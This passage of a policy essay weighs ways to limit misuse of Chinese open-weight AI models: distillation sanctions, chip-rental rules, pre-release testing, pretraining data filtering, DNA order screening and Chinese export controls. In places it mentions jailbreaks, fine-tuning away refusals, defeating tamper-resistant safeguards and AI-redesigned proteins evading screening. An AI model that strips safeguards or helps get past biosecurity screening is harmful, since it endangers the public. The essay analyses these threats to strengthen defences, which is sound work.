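Even well-enforced sanctions for distillation would be a poor way to get safer models. They would apply to a company that distilled Claude and then added excellent safeguards, but not to one that published an unprotected model without ever using Claude. Sanctions also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

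### The November chip rule

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts access to a different resource, computing power. Chinese developers have been renting American chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. Data-centre operators now need a licence to supply a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Business Times. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 similar chips.

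VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that guidance from 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which officials will decide case by case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the curbs and the defences against distillation affect different stages of training. A developer without American outputs has less material for post-training, which slows updates to existing models fairly soon, while one that can't rent chips may struggle to pre-train its next flagship.

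The chip rule could cause the longer delay. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing capacity. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Chan expects the American lead to widen for now, but thinks the change could eventually make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

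Slowing the development of a flagship model delays both a model that can help with biological weapons and a better tool for the police. It doesn't restrict Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, whose weights are already public, and a police force can keep running those models on computers in China. A shortage of chips may also encourage more distillation.

### Making any capable model harder to misuse

Tests before release can catch a weakness while the developer can still fix it, which matters most for open-weight models because published weights can't be recalled. These tests can be as simple as trying jailbreaks published for the previous model, which would have exposed the weakness that FAR.AI found in DeepSeek V4 Pro. A useful test of an open-weight model also has to measure what it can do once its refusals have been trained away, since a serious attacker would remove them.

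Testing a model for dangerous abilities protects nobody if the developer publishes it regardless of the result. Toner recommends that American companies disclose the results of such tests, if necessary only to the government or an independent auditor. A House draft called the FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for model safeguards, according to Kasanmascheff. An American law would be much harder to enforce against Chinese developers who publish weights from Beijing than against American companies.

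Removing hazardous text from the training data is a more fundamental safeguard, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. The best public experiment on biology, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subjects and about as well on everything else. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as defences added after pre-training could withstand. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

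The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example from a search. Filtering therefore helps more against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against a trained biologist with the right papers. A much larger model might also use the rest of its scientific knowledge to work out some of what was filtered out. Filtering would make the model less useful to legitimate virologists, which may be one reason developers hesitate to do it.

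Moonshot has already filtered its data for hacking, and a developer could do the same for biology. Filtering doesn't require cooperation from the developer of the original model, so a distilled model could end up with better protection against biological misuse than an unfiltered model trained without distillation.

Researchers have also tried to build refusals that survive retraining. Typically, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. The results have been disappointing, even for supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. Attackers can choose settings that the designers never simulated. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Chinese researchers have published work on this problem and on unlearning harmful data, so interest extends beyond American companies.

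None of these methods affects surveillance, which relies on general skills such as summarising messages and recognising names. A developer can remove a few kinds of text about pathogens from the training data and still have a useful model, but a language model without those general skills would be of little use.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers can stop some biological attacks without knowing which model the attacker used. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, they check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. An attacker may look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, so the protection depends on how many do.

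Screening could help a lot. In the earlier invented example, a novice with a good model had a 2.4% chance of success overall. If screening cut the chance of getting the materials from 30% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to 0.8%, close to the 0.6% for a novice without AI.

AI can also weaken the screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Kimi K3's partial success on the *ABC-Bench* task about getting past such screening is another reason to keep improving the screening.

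Screening costs suppliers money and delays some legitimate orders. It also can't stop an attacker who already has a sample of a pathogen. But it is the only measure here that still works after a dangerous model's weights are public.

### China's draft export limits

China's government has begun to treat some AI as too dangerous to send abroad. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Comments closed on 15 November. The proposal isn't final, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day it came out, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

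etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), from a Hong Kong financial news site, reports that the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and require licences for technology that helps find software flaws. The commerce ministry says it wants to keep such tools away from non-state attackers. That is close to the American worry about misuse, though the AI provisions concentrate on hacking. A separate provision would ban exports of technology for certain genetic changes to pathogens. It is about laboratory technology, not a chatbot that gives advice.

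The draft would also require licences to export the core technology of the most powerful general models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, which no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached by 20 October
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had, including Kimi K3
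- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

Under the last of these, a developer could need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

China's draft export curbs would exempt technology that is already public, and the government promises automatic licences and other shortcuts for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The curbs could therefore keep some hacking tools in China without closing the safeguard gap in open-weight models.

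They are even less relevant to surveillance. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that the draft would ban the export of AI agents that serve national defence and core government work. The ban would keep the state's own systems in China and leave the state free to use them.

### Talks and shared standards

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters report, says the Americans warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no concrete commitments. The reported discussion was about intellectual property, and an agreement on those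 terms could end the copying without making any Chinese model safer.

The two governments now have a better place to discuss safety. In September they set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. They could use the framework to agree on a few rules for anyone who publishes a very capable model, such as filtering out the most dangerous biological text and testing the model with its refusals removed.

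Such an agreement would be easier to check than most, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test its answers without entering a laboratory in Hangzhou. Both governments would benefit, since an engineered virus could spread in either country. The American side would have to accept the same rules for models such as Beam and gpt-oss.

The two countries still define a safe model somewhat differently. AI Safety in China describes a Chinese report that found foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. But Chinese testers also consider frontier risks. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and warned that such models could enable large autonomous cyberattacks.

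The difference in meaning is the central problem for surveillance, because a standard against misuse requires someone to decide what counts as misuse, and inside China that would be the government whose police run the monitoring. A Chinese model that avoids forbidden political topics does well on a test of compliance with domestic policy, but an officer who uses it to find people who discuss those topics may not be breaking any Chinese rule. The Chinese government has good reason to stop people from using Kimi K3 to make a virus, but no comparable reason to stop its own police from using it to read messages.
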